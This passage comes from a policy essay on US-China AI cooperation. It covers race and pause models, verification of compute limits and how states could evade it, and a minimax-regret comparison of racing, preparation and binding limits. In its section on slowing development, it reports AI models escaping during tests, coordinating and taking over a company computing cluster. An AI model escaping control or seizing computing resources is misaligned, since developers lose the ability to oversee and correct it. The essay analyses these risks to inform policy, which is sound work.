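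Sabotage may also be less effective than Root's result suggests. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Weak sabotage might still be tempting if it required few resources and was hard to trace. It could damage relations without stopping either programme, which would be worse for cooperation than a threat strong enough to deter.

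### Trust and transparency

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how much two competing companies need to know about each other before they will stop improving their technology. They say the model may also apply to states. Each company keeps improving its technology until it stops for good. Progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's, but until both have stopped, a disaster could end all profits for both, as if the next improvement might cross an unseen threshold.

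If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Competition may still carry them further than a monopolist would go.

The longer a company takes to learn that its rival has stopped, the more ground the rival loses by stopping first, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If the delay is shorter, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each company would prefer to stop second.

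Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival will never stop, and measure trust by the probability that it is willing to stop. In their illustration, a continued race would lead to disaster after one period on average. Suppose news of a stop takes two periods on average to arrive. By their formulas, if trust is below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, the companies may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile. At 50%, the chance that two companies willing to stop would race forever is at most about 4%.

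These percentages are low because the danger is extreme. If the disaster rate were 40% lower, trust would have to be above 38% for the companies to avoid racing forever. As in the RAND model, players need more trust when the danger is smaller.

More transparency can keep companies from stopping. Suppose trust is about 8%. If news that one company has stopped takes longer than 2.3 periods on average to reach the other, the two can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news arrives faster than that. In this example, the harm occurs only when trust is between roughly 7% and 12%, so it is a weak argument against transparency in general. It gives companies more reason to agree on a shared date to stop instead of waiting for someone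 to go first.

In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark concludes from the paper that a slowdown will require companies to share information about their development and others to have tools to verify that information. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. His conclusion fits most of the results, but the verification tools would need to work quickly.

Assuming that a stop is permanent is a strong assumption, since a government that pauses AI development can resume it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the most capable system is ahead of safety research, so a pause doesn't remove the risk until safety catches up. Companies with equally capable systems are "pacing" when they advance in step with safety research.

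When two equally advanced companies start at the safety threshold, they do better by pacing than by racing if the rate of disaster in a race exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. For example, if profits grow by 20% a year when both companies race, and safety advances at half the speed of a race, pacing reduces profit growth by 10 percentage points. Both companies then do better by pacing if racing carries a disaster rate above about 10% a year.

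That doesn't guarantee they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast research doesn't remove the racing equilibrium. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This matters for states as well, since a company's internal models may be well ahead of the ones it has released.

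### Not knowing where the danger begins

In an experiment published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people cooperate when they know the threshold for a disaster and when they don't. Groups of ten could contribute tokens to prevent a loss that would otherwise hit every member. Some groups knew they needed 150 tokens, while others knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Members could announce targets and make pledges before contributing, but they didn't have to keep their pledges.

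Groups usually reached the threshold when they knew what it was, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm. In later experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of possible thresholds. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was below a certain width, but almost never did when it was wider.

For example, suppose ten people would each lose 15 in a disaster, and a token costs 1. If the group has 149 tokens and needs 150, anyone who adds the last one spends 1 to avoid losing 15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each token added within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the person who pays for it and 1.5 to the group. All ten would gain if everybody contributed, but each does better by keeping the token, so uncertainty about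 the threshold changes the game from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

Nobody knows which capability would make AI catastrophic, so governments are closer to the groups with the wide range. Each could reasonably think that one more model is unlikely to be the dangerous one. A threshold for automated AI research, like the one IFP proposes, might narrow the range, because states would know what they had promised not to cross. But a state that slightly exceeded the agreed threshold might suffer nothing, because that threshold is arbitrary and isn't the real one. In the experiment, everyone who stopped short of a known threshold suffered the loss.

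In other ways, the experiment may overstate how much uncertainty would weaken cooperation on AI. Each person in a group of ten bears a tenth of the harm from holding back a token, but the United States and China would each bear a much larger share if only those two countries matter. The experiment also allowed only one round of contributions, whereas states can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies can still stop in time even though the threshold is unknown. Uncertainty about the danger therefore seems likely to weaken cooperation on AI, but not as surely as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups.

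### Not knowing who would win

Uncertainty about who will win can help rivals agree on rules, because people who don't know which position they will occupy have a reason to choose rules acceptable from every position. Economists sometimes call this a veil of uncertainty. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability also took the fewest risks.

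The RAND payoffs show how knowing who is ahead can prevent an agreement. Suppose racing lowers each of two countries' payoffs by 15, winning is worth 80 more than losing, and an agreement would give them equal chances of reaching AGI first. If neither knows which is ahead, each expects a 50% chance of winning with or without the agreement, so both gain 15 by signing. If they learn that one has an 80% chance of winning a race, the agreement would reduce that country's chance by 30 percentage points. By signing, it would lose 24 from its lower chance of winning and gain 15 from not racing, so it refuses.

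The trailing country would still be eager to sign, which may make the leader more suspicious. An agreement could keep the leader's advantage by slowing both sides equally, but the trailing country would then have to accept second place. It might do so if the danger were large or if it received a share of the gains.

For this reason, it is best to agree on rules before anyone has a clear lead. That chance may be passing, since China would be less likely to trust an American proposal that preserved the current eight-month American lead. But that lead may not last, and neither government knows whether it would control an advanced AI if it built one first. A state that doubts its control has less to lose by giving up first place.

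Research into how capable AI must be to become dangerous should make cooperation easier if it narrows the range of estimates, but detailed information about which state is ahead may make cooperation harder. Governments could therefore share findings about dangerous behaviour while keeping training methods and performance forecasts private. They can't separate these kinds of information completely, because a report that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold also reveals how capable it is.

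### What inspectors could check

In every version of the RAND model, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation will work only if each country can check on the other.

Imperfect checks can be enough to deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma table, each country gets 60 if both hold back. A country that cheats gets 70 if its rival fails to notice in time and 50 if the rival notices and races too. Cheating is therefore worse on average than holding back if the chance of timely detection is above 50%. If winning were worth 200 instead of 100, the chance would have to be above 78%. Checks that are good enough for today's models might therefore fail to deter a state that thinks it is close to superintelligence, because winning would seem more valuable.

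Inspectors could look at three things. The last column gives a rough judgement of how ready each method was in 2026.

| What inspectors check | What they can learn | How a state could cheat | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and cooling | Whether a large data centre is busy | Train a forbidden model in a centre that may legally be busy | Usable for large, known sites |
| Chip workloads | Whether the chips seem to be training a model or serving users | Disguise one kind of work as the other | Research and early designs |
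| Repeated computations | Whether a sample of the declared work matches the records | Do the forbidden work on undeclared chips | Feasible in principle, with no routine use between rivals |

Large data centres need power lines and cooling equipment, which are hard to hide from satellites. Measuring power use is most useful for verifying a complete halt, because any heavy use would then be suspicious. It is much less useful if states are allowed to keep running existing models, since a chip can draw similar amounts of power for permitted and forbidden work.

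Inspectors could try to tell training from serving users by measuring the traffic between chips. Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange a lot of data, while serving users often requires less. But developers now do much of their training by having a model produce many answers and rewarding the good ones. Producing the answers looks a lot like serving users, so traffic is becoming a less reliable way to tell the two apart.

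Inspectors can get stronger evidence by repeating some of the developer's computations. The developer keeps a tamper-proof record of its work, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces on a machine they trust. If 5% of the recorded pieces are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors need access to the relevant data and model, or a secure machine that can use both without revealing them. They also have to allow for small differences in the results, because chips don't always round numbers the same way.

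Repeated inspections won't reveal chips that the state never declared. To find those, inspectors would need records of chip production and sales, as well as intelligence about secret sites. Combining methods makes cheating harder, but it also exposes more about the country's data centres.

These methods were far from ready for a treaty in 2026. IFP was still asking the US government to fund a pilot data centre for testing them, and no public agreement let American or Chinese inspectors use them in the other country. A laboratory test wouldn't show how well they work against a government that is trying to defeat them. A useful pilot would include a separate team paid to cheat and measure how often the inspectors caught it.

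### What nuclear arms control does and doesn't show

Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms agreements and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where adversaries restrained themselves when they faced a shared danger. The nuclear agreements are the better evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972 and used satellites to check each other's compliance. A 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. The two countries remained enemies, so states don't need to be friendly to accept limits.

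The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it. States can agree that a technology is terrible and still cheat because they suspect others will.

Missiles were also easier to monitor than AI is likely to be. Inspectors could count silos and missiles, but a model's weights fit on portable storage, so AI verification has to focus on chips and data centres.

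Small violations also mattered less in nuclear arms control, because each superpower had thousands of warheads and hiding a few dozen more wouldn't have let it disarm the other. If a few extra months of secret training could produce a decisive advantage, an AI treaty would need to catch much smaller violations. Someone who expects AI to advance more gradually can accept weaker checks.

Arms control also took a long time. The first limits on long-range missiles came 27 years after Hiroshima, and inspectors began visiting missile bases only in the late 1980s. Governments can shorten the wait by developing checks before they negotiate, and the United States can test most of them in its own data centres without China's agreement.

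## How the ranking changes with capabilities, timing and risk

Governments may need those checks before they have had time to develop them. Timing is one of several unknowns that can change which AI policy has the smallest maximum regret. The table compares three policies in three futures. In the first, AI stays mild. In the second, a rival state has powerful AI that it can control. In the third, AI escapes control if developers rush. The payoffs are illustrative, not estimates. They count the effects on everybody and range from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for the best result in a mild future.

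| Policy | AI mild | Controllable AI in rival hands | AI escapes if rushed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Preparatory cooperation | 95 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Binding limits | 50 | 65 | 80 | 50 |

The best payoffs in the three futures are 100, 70 and 80. Racing falls short of these by 0, 20 and 80; preparation by 5, 0 and 40; and binding limits by 50, 5 and 0. Preparation ranks first under minimax regret because its largest regret, 40, is the smallest of the three. But 40 isn't low, since it is half the best payoff in the third future and only 10 less than the largest regret of binding limits. Someone who accepts a regret of at most 20 would have to reject all three policies.

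### Higher stakes in both directions

More capable AI could cure more diseases and could also do more harm, so it would change both the first and third columns. If a worse catastrophe made the gaps between policies in the third column 50% larger, preparation's largest regret would rise to 60, and binding limits would rank first with 50. Any increase in those gaps above 25% would change the ranking.

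If the gaps in the first column also doubled, because a safe AI would bring more benefits than the table assumes, binding limits would have a regret of 100 and preparation would rank first again. If both columns grew in proportion, the ranking would stay the same. Someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence is near therefore doesn't have to switch from preparation to limits. The choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with years of delayed benefits, which better forecasts of AI capabilities won't determine.

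### Could an agreement come in time?

Preparation's score of 40 in the third future depends on the chance that a working agreement arrives before the danger does. Suppose preparation scores 80, as much as immediate limits, if the agreement arrives in time, and 0 otherwise. A score of 40 then means an even chance of an agreement in time. If the chance is below three in eight, preparation scores less than 30, its regret is above 50, and binding limits rank first. Preparation's regret is 20 or less only if the chance is at least three in four.

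Much of the wait would be for verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that some weaker checks need much less time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a state could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, in *AI Verification* (2026), is more optimistic about starting with confidential computing, a feature of existing chips that keeps data secret while letting outsiders confirm which program ran.

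| Check | When states could use it | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Immediately | States must open their data centres | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | After little preparation | Staff may be loyal, or good liars | Baker and colleagues |
| Confidential computing | Now, for commercial models | A great power might break it | Harack |
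| Secure processors added to existing chips | Design and testing could take under two years | Somebody must then install them | Scher and Thiergart |
| Detailed rules on data-centre computations | After about five years of serious effort | States need new hardware and a data centre that both sides trust | Harack and colleagues |

The five-year estimate may be too long, because Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions. For example, they assume that developers can train a large model across many small data centres and that algorithms improve quickly. But the five years begin only once a serious effort starts. By what IFP calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification.

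If governments began work on the checks at the start of 2027, they would finish at the end of 2031. The leaders of the AI companies expect to automate their own research much sooner. According to IFP, Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. Both have commercial reasons to say they are close. A simple model by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The checks would be ready just in time on METR's estimate, but almost four years late on the companies' estimates.

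METR also measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete. IFP says this length doubles about every seven months, but the UK AI Security Institute put the recent doubling time nearer four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). In the two years it might take to develop the secure processors, the length of task AI can complete would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and about 50-fold at the faster.

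Automating research might not speed up progress, however. IFP reports that Epoch AI, which tracks AI systems independently, had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend. Soon after GPT-5's release in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

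That near-agreement suggests new evidence could help governments decide. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from an expert workshop in July 2025 that more data on automated research may not resolve the disagreement, because people interpret the data using different assumptions about how AI research works. CSET also warned that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. This weakens the argument for preparing now and deciding later, because deciding later helps little if the evidence stays ambiguous until it is too late. Governments can reduce the problem by agreeing on a threshold beforehand. They would then only have to establish whether AI had reached it, though that would still require honest information from the companies.

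*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked. In it, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues include forums for international coordination among investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They also admit that many preparations wouldn't mature in time if AGI arrived as early as some credible forecasters expect. They see this as a reason to hurry, which is fair, but it also means a slow programme of preparation isn't robust to the shortest timelines.

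The current talks are far from an agreement on limits. None of the plans described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) would let either country check the other's data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen summit produced promises of more AI cooperation but no major breakthrough.

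A short deadline is also bad for binding limits. IFP thinks a reliable agreement today would probably require intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. States that couldn't tell dangerous work from harmless work might have to stop both. If this lowered the payoff of limits in the mild future from 50 to 30, their largest regret would be 70, and preparation would rank first unless it scored below 10 in the third future. The lack of time therefore favours spending on verification over talks that leave verification for later, but it doesn't automatically favour immediate limits.

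The two policies can also overlap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty but also proposes building up to it in stages. Under such a plan, states would commit first and strengthen the checks afterwards, whereas IFP wants the guidelines and checks before anyone commits to using them.

### Cheating that nobody sees

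If a rival signed an agreement but secretly kept racing, binding limits might score 50, 20 and 10 instead of 50, 65 and 80, because they would slow only the states that obeyed them. Preparation would then be the best policy in the second and third futures, and its largest regret would fall to 5.

The score of 40 for preparation in the third future depended on the chance of a later agreement. If the rival could cheat on that agreement too, preparation might score only 5. Binding limits would then be the best policy in that future, with 10, and preparation's largest regret would still be 5. But as in the farmer's locust year, the regret is small because every policy on the list ends close to catastrophe, so choosing differently would hardly help. A government in this position should look for policies that aren't on the list, such as better defences or intelligence.

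The risk of cheating can fall anywhere between zero and certainty. If there were a one-in-five chance that the rival cheats on immediate limits without being detected, those limits would score an average of 66 in the third future. If preparation still scored 40 because it had produced better checks, its regret would be 26.

Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly train a large model, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. They prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres later, because few companies make the chips. Tracking would work better for new chips than for those already in use, some of which have been smuggled.

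Baker and colleagues recommend several independent kinds of checks, so that one might catch a cheat who defeats another. If three checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and evading one did not change the odds of evading the others, together they would catch 87.5% of violations. But the checks may be less independent than that, because a state that can disguise its computations might also be able to intimidate whistleblowers.

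### How long a lead or a two-country deal would last

The second future depends partly on how long the United States keeps its lead of about eight months over China. According to IFP, models whose weights anyone can download are behind by about the same amount. IFP expects Chinese organisations to have widely usable models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026.

IFP thinks better policy might extend the American lead to more than two years in the best case. According to an industry estimate, stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones would add about seven months. That would bring the lead to 15 months, so chip controls would have to add another nine to reach two years. Elsewhere, IFP expects them to add "several". A two-year lead is possible, but only if nearly everything goes well, including preventing the theft of model weights.

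If a long lead kept powerful AI out of rival hands, racing might score 90 in the second future instead of 50. Preparation would then have a regret of 20 there, but its largest regret would remain 40, so it would still be the minimax-regret choice. Racing could, however, come out ahead on expected value. If the three futures have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, racing's average would rise from 65 to 77, just above preparation's 76.5. People who agree about the risk of losing control can therefore still disagree about racing because they differ on whether a lead would last.

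Trying to extend the lead may also make an agreement harder to reach. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected to November's American chip rules. China also threatened countermeasures, and it can restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium.

An agreement between the United States and China would also come under pressure as other developers caught up. At the low end of IFP's estimate, the computing power needed to train a given model falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be two years behind, and one with a thousandth would be three years behind. These delays are probably too long. China has about a tenth of America's computing power, which would put it a year behind by the same calculation, but it is actually about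 eight months behind. Scaling the other delays down in proportion gives 16 months and two years.

These figures describe a world without an agreement. If the leading companies slowed down, their rivals would have fewer new methods to copy, so the spread might take longer. But if a company published the weights of a dangerous model, other countries wouldn't need to train their own. A two-country deal would therefore have to cover publication as well as training, and would probably need to expand fairly soon to include other countries with many advanced chips.

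How long the deal lasts also affects when states should start it. Suppose other countries will be able to build dangerous AI three years from now, whatever the two leaders do. If preparation takes two years, a later agreement provides only one year of limits before then, while immediate limits provide three. If safety research needs two years free of racing, only immediate limits would provide them. Preparation is much more attractive if it also brings in those other countries, as IFP proposes to do through the network of AI institutes.

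### Would slower development keep AI under control?

The third column assumes that AI escapes because developers rush. The OpenAI models that escaped during tests in July worked together and took over one of the company's computing clusters, according to IFP. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents, also during tests.

Whether slowing down would help depends on why the models escaped. If the cause was weak monitoring, more time would let developers improve it. If the cause was that common training methods make models pursue a goal by any available means, developers would need different methods, and nobody knows how long those would take to find. Binding limits deserve a score near 80 only if they last long enough for researchers to fix the cause.

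Extra time would probably help with testing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) states that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. If an agreement slowed frontier development, testing might catch up. A good test wouldn't make a dangerous model safe, but it would give developers a better basis for deciding whether to stop or continue.

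If only the first and third futures are possible, preparation is better than racing once the probability of the third, dangerous future exceeds about 11%. If that probability is p, racing has an expected value of 100(1 − p), and preparation has one of 95(1 − p) + 40p. These are equal when 5(1 − p) = 40p, which gives p = 1/9. Above about 53%, binding limits are better than preparation.

The 11% figure depends on how much worse preparation does than racing in the mild future and how much better it does in the dangerous one. The table gives the probability of the dangerous future above which preparation is better than racing.

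| Cost of preparation if AI is mild | Gain of 10 if AI is dangerous | Gain of 40 | Gain of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% | 6% |
| 20 | 67% | 33% | 20% |

A loss of 5 is probably too high for talks and research alone, but more reasonable if it includes the risks of leaks and unnecessary limits. The gain of 10 reflects the view of people who doubt that talks will produce an agreement in time. Even they should favour preparation if the loss from it is only 1 and they think the dangerous future is more than 9% likely.

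Forecasters disagree enough to fall on opposite sides of the 11% threshold. In METR's survey, the experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The events included a disaster as bad as COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. None of them is the same as AI escaping control, and rapid growth in energy use might accompany a very good future. With only 18 participants, the survey is too small to determine which probability to use, but it suggests that racing and preparing can both look sensible to informed people who agree on the payoffs.

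In the second future of the original table, where a rival has controllable AI, preparation also scores 20 higher than racing. If that future is at least 20% likely, preparation's expected value is at least as high as racing's, even with no chance of AI escaping. Preparation can therefore appeal to people who don't worry about losing control, as long as they think talks would make powerful rivals less dangerous to each other.

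### When even the direction of the effect is unknown

All these calculations assume that people can tell which policies help in each future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves questions this kind of assumption in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost any action has unpredictable effects that may continue for centuries. Helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which could change when they have children and therefore which children are born. Greaves thinks we can usually set such effects aside, because we have no more reason to expect them to be good than bad.

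In her more troubling cases, we have specific reasons on both sides and can't weigh them against each other. For example, a charity that prevents malaria deaths also affects the size of the population, which could help or harm later generations in several ways. Treating the two possibilities as equally likely would be arbitrary. A small extra benefit would settle the choice if the two options were exactly equal, but it wouldn't in these cases.

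AI diplomacy is one such case. Talks might build trust, or start a race by revealing that a rival is close behind. Limits might give safety researchers more time, or move development to a less careful country. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development. A campaign for cooperation that warns ministers AGI is near could therefore backfire by persuading them to try to build it first.

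In the original table, preparation beats racing by 40 in the third future. Suppose instead that the difference could be anywhere from −20 to 60, and nobody can justify one number over another. If the third future is 30% likely and the mild one 70%, preparation's expected advantage over racing is between −9.5 and 14.5, so it is unclear which option has the higher expected value.

One reply to cluelessness is to make a best guess anyway, since governments can't avoid choosing and the long-run effects of racing are as hard to predict as those of cooperation. This is a good answer to anyone who treats cluelessness as a reason to carry on as before, but it gives us little confidence in the guess, and two careful people could reach opposite ones.

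We could instead choose by minimax regret, which selects preparation across the range above because preparing could turn out at most 9.5 worse than racing, while racing could turn out as much as 14.5 worse than preparing. But someone who thinks the range runs from −60 to 20 would get the opposite answer, and choosing the ends of the range requires some of the knowledge we lack.

It may also be reasonable to focus on effects we can foresee. An incident channel could prevent a mistaken retaliation next year, and many of its other effects may fade. This approach works less well for decisions about superintelligence, because the people who consider these decisions most important expect some of the results to be permanent.

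The permanence of some outcomes might make the long-run effects of policy easier to judge. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that some actions change the chance of the world entering a very long-lasting state, of which extinction is the clearest example. If a policy makes extinction less likely, we know something important about its effect on the distant future without having to predict everything in between. We would still need reason to believe that the future would be good on the whole and that the policy does reduce the risk. The argument therefore helps most with policies whose short-run effect on the danger is fairly clear, such as fixing a security flaw that would let a model escape. It helps less with a treaty that might either slow a race or cause it to continue in secret.

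People who are unsure whether a policy would help or harm can also choose steps they can learn from and easily undo. A government could try shared testing for a year, see whether its rival became more cautious, and stop if it didn't. The trial would replace some guesses about the rival with observations, though it wouldn't show what happens a century later. It is useful only if later officials are willing to act on what they learn and the trial hasn't already caused a change they can't reverse.
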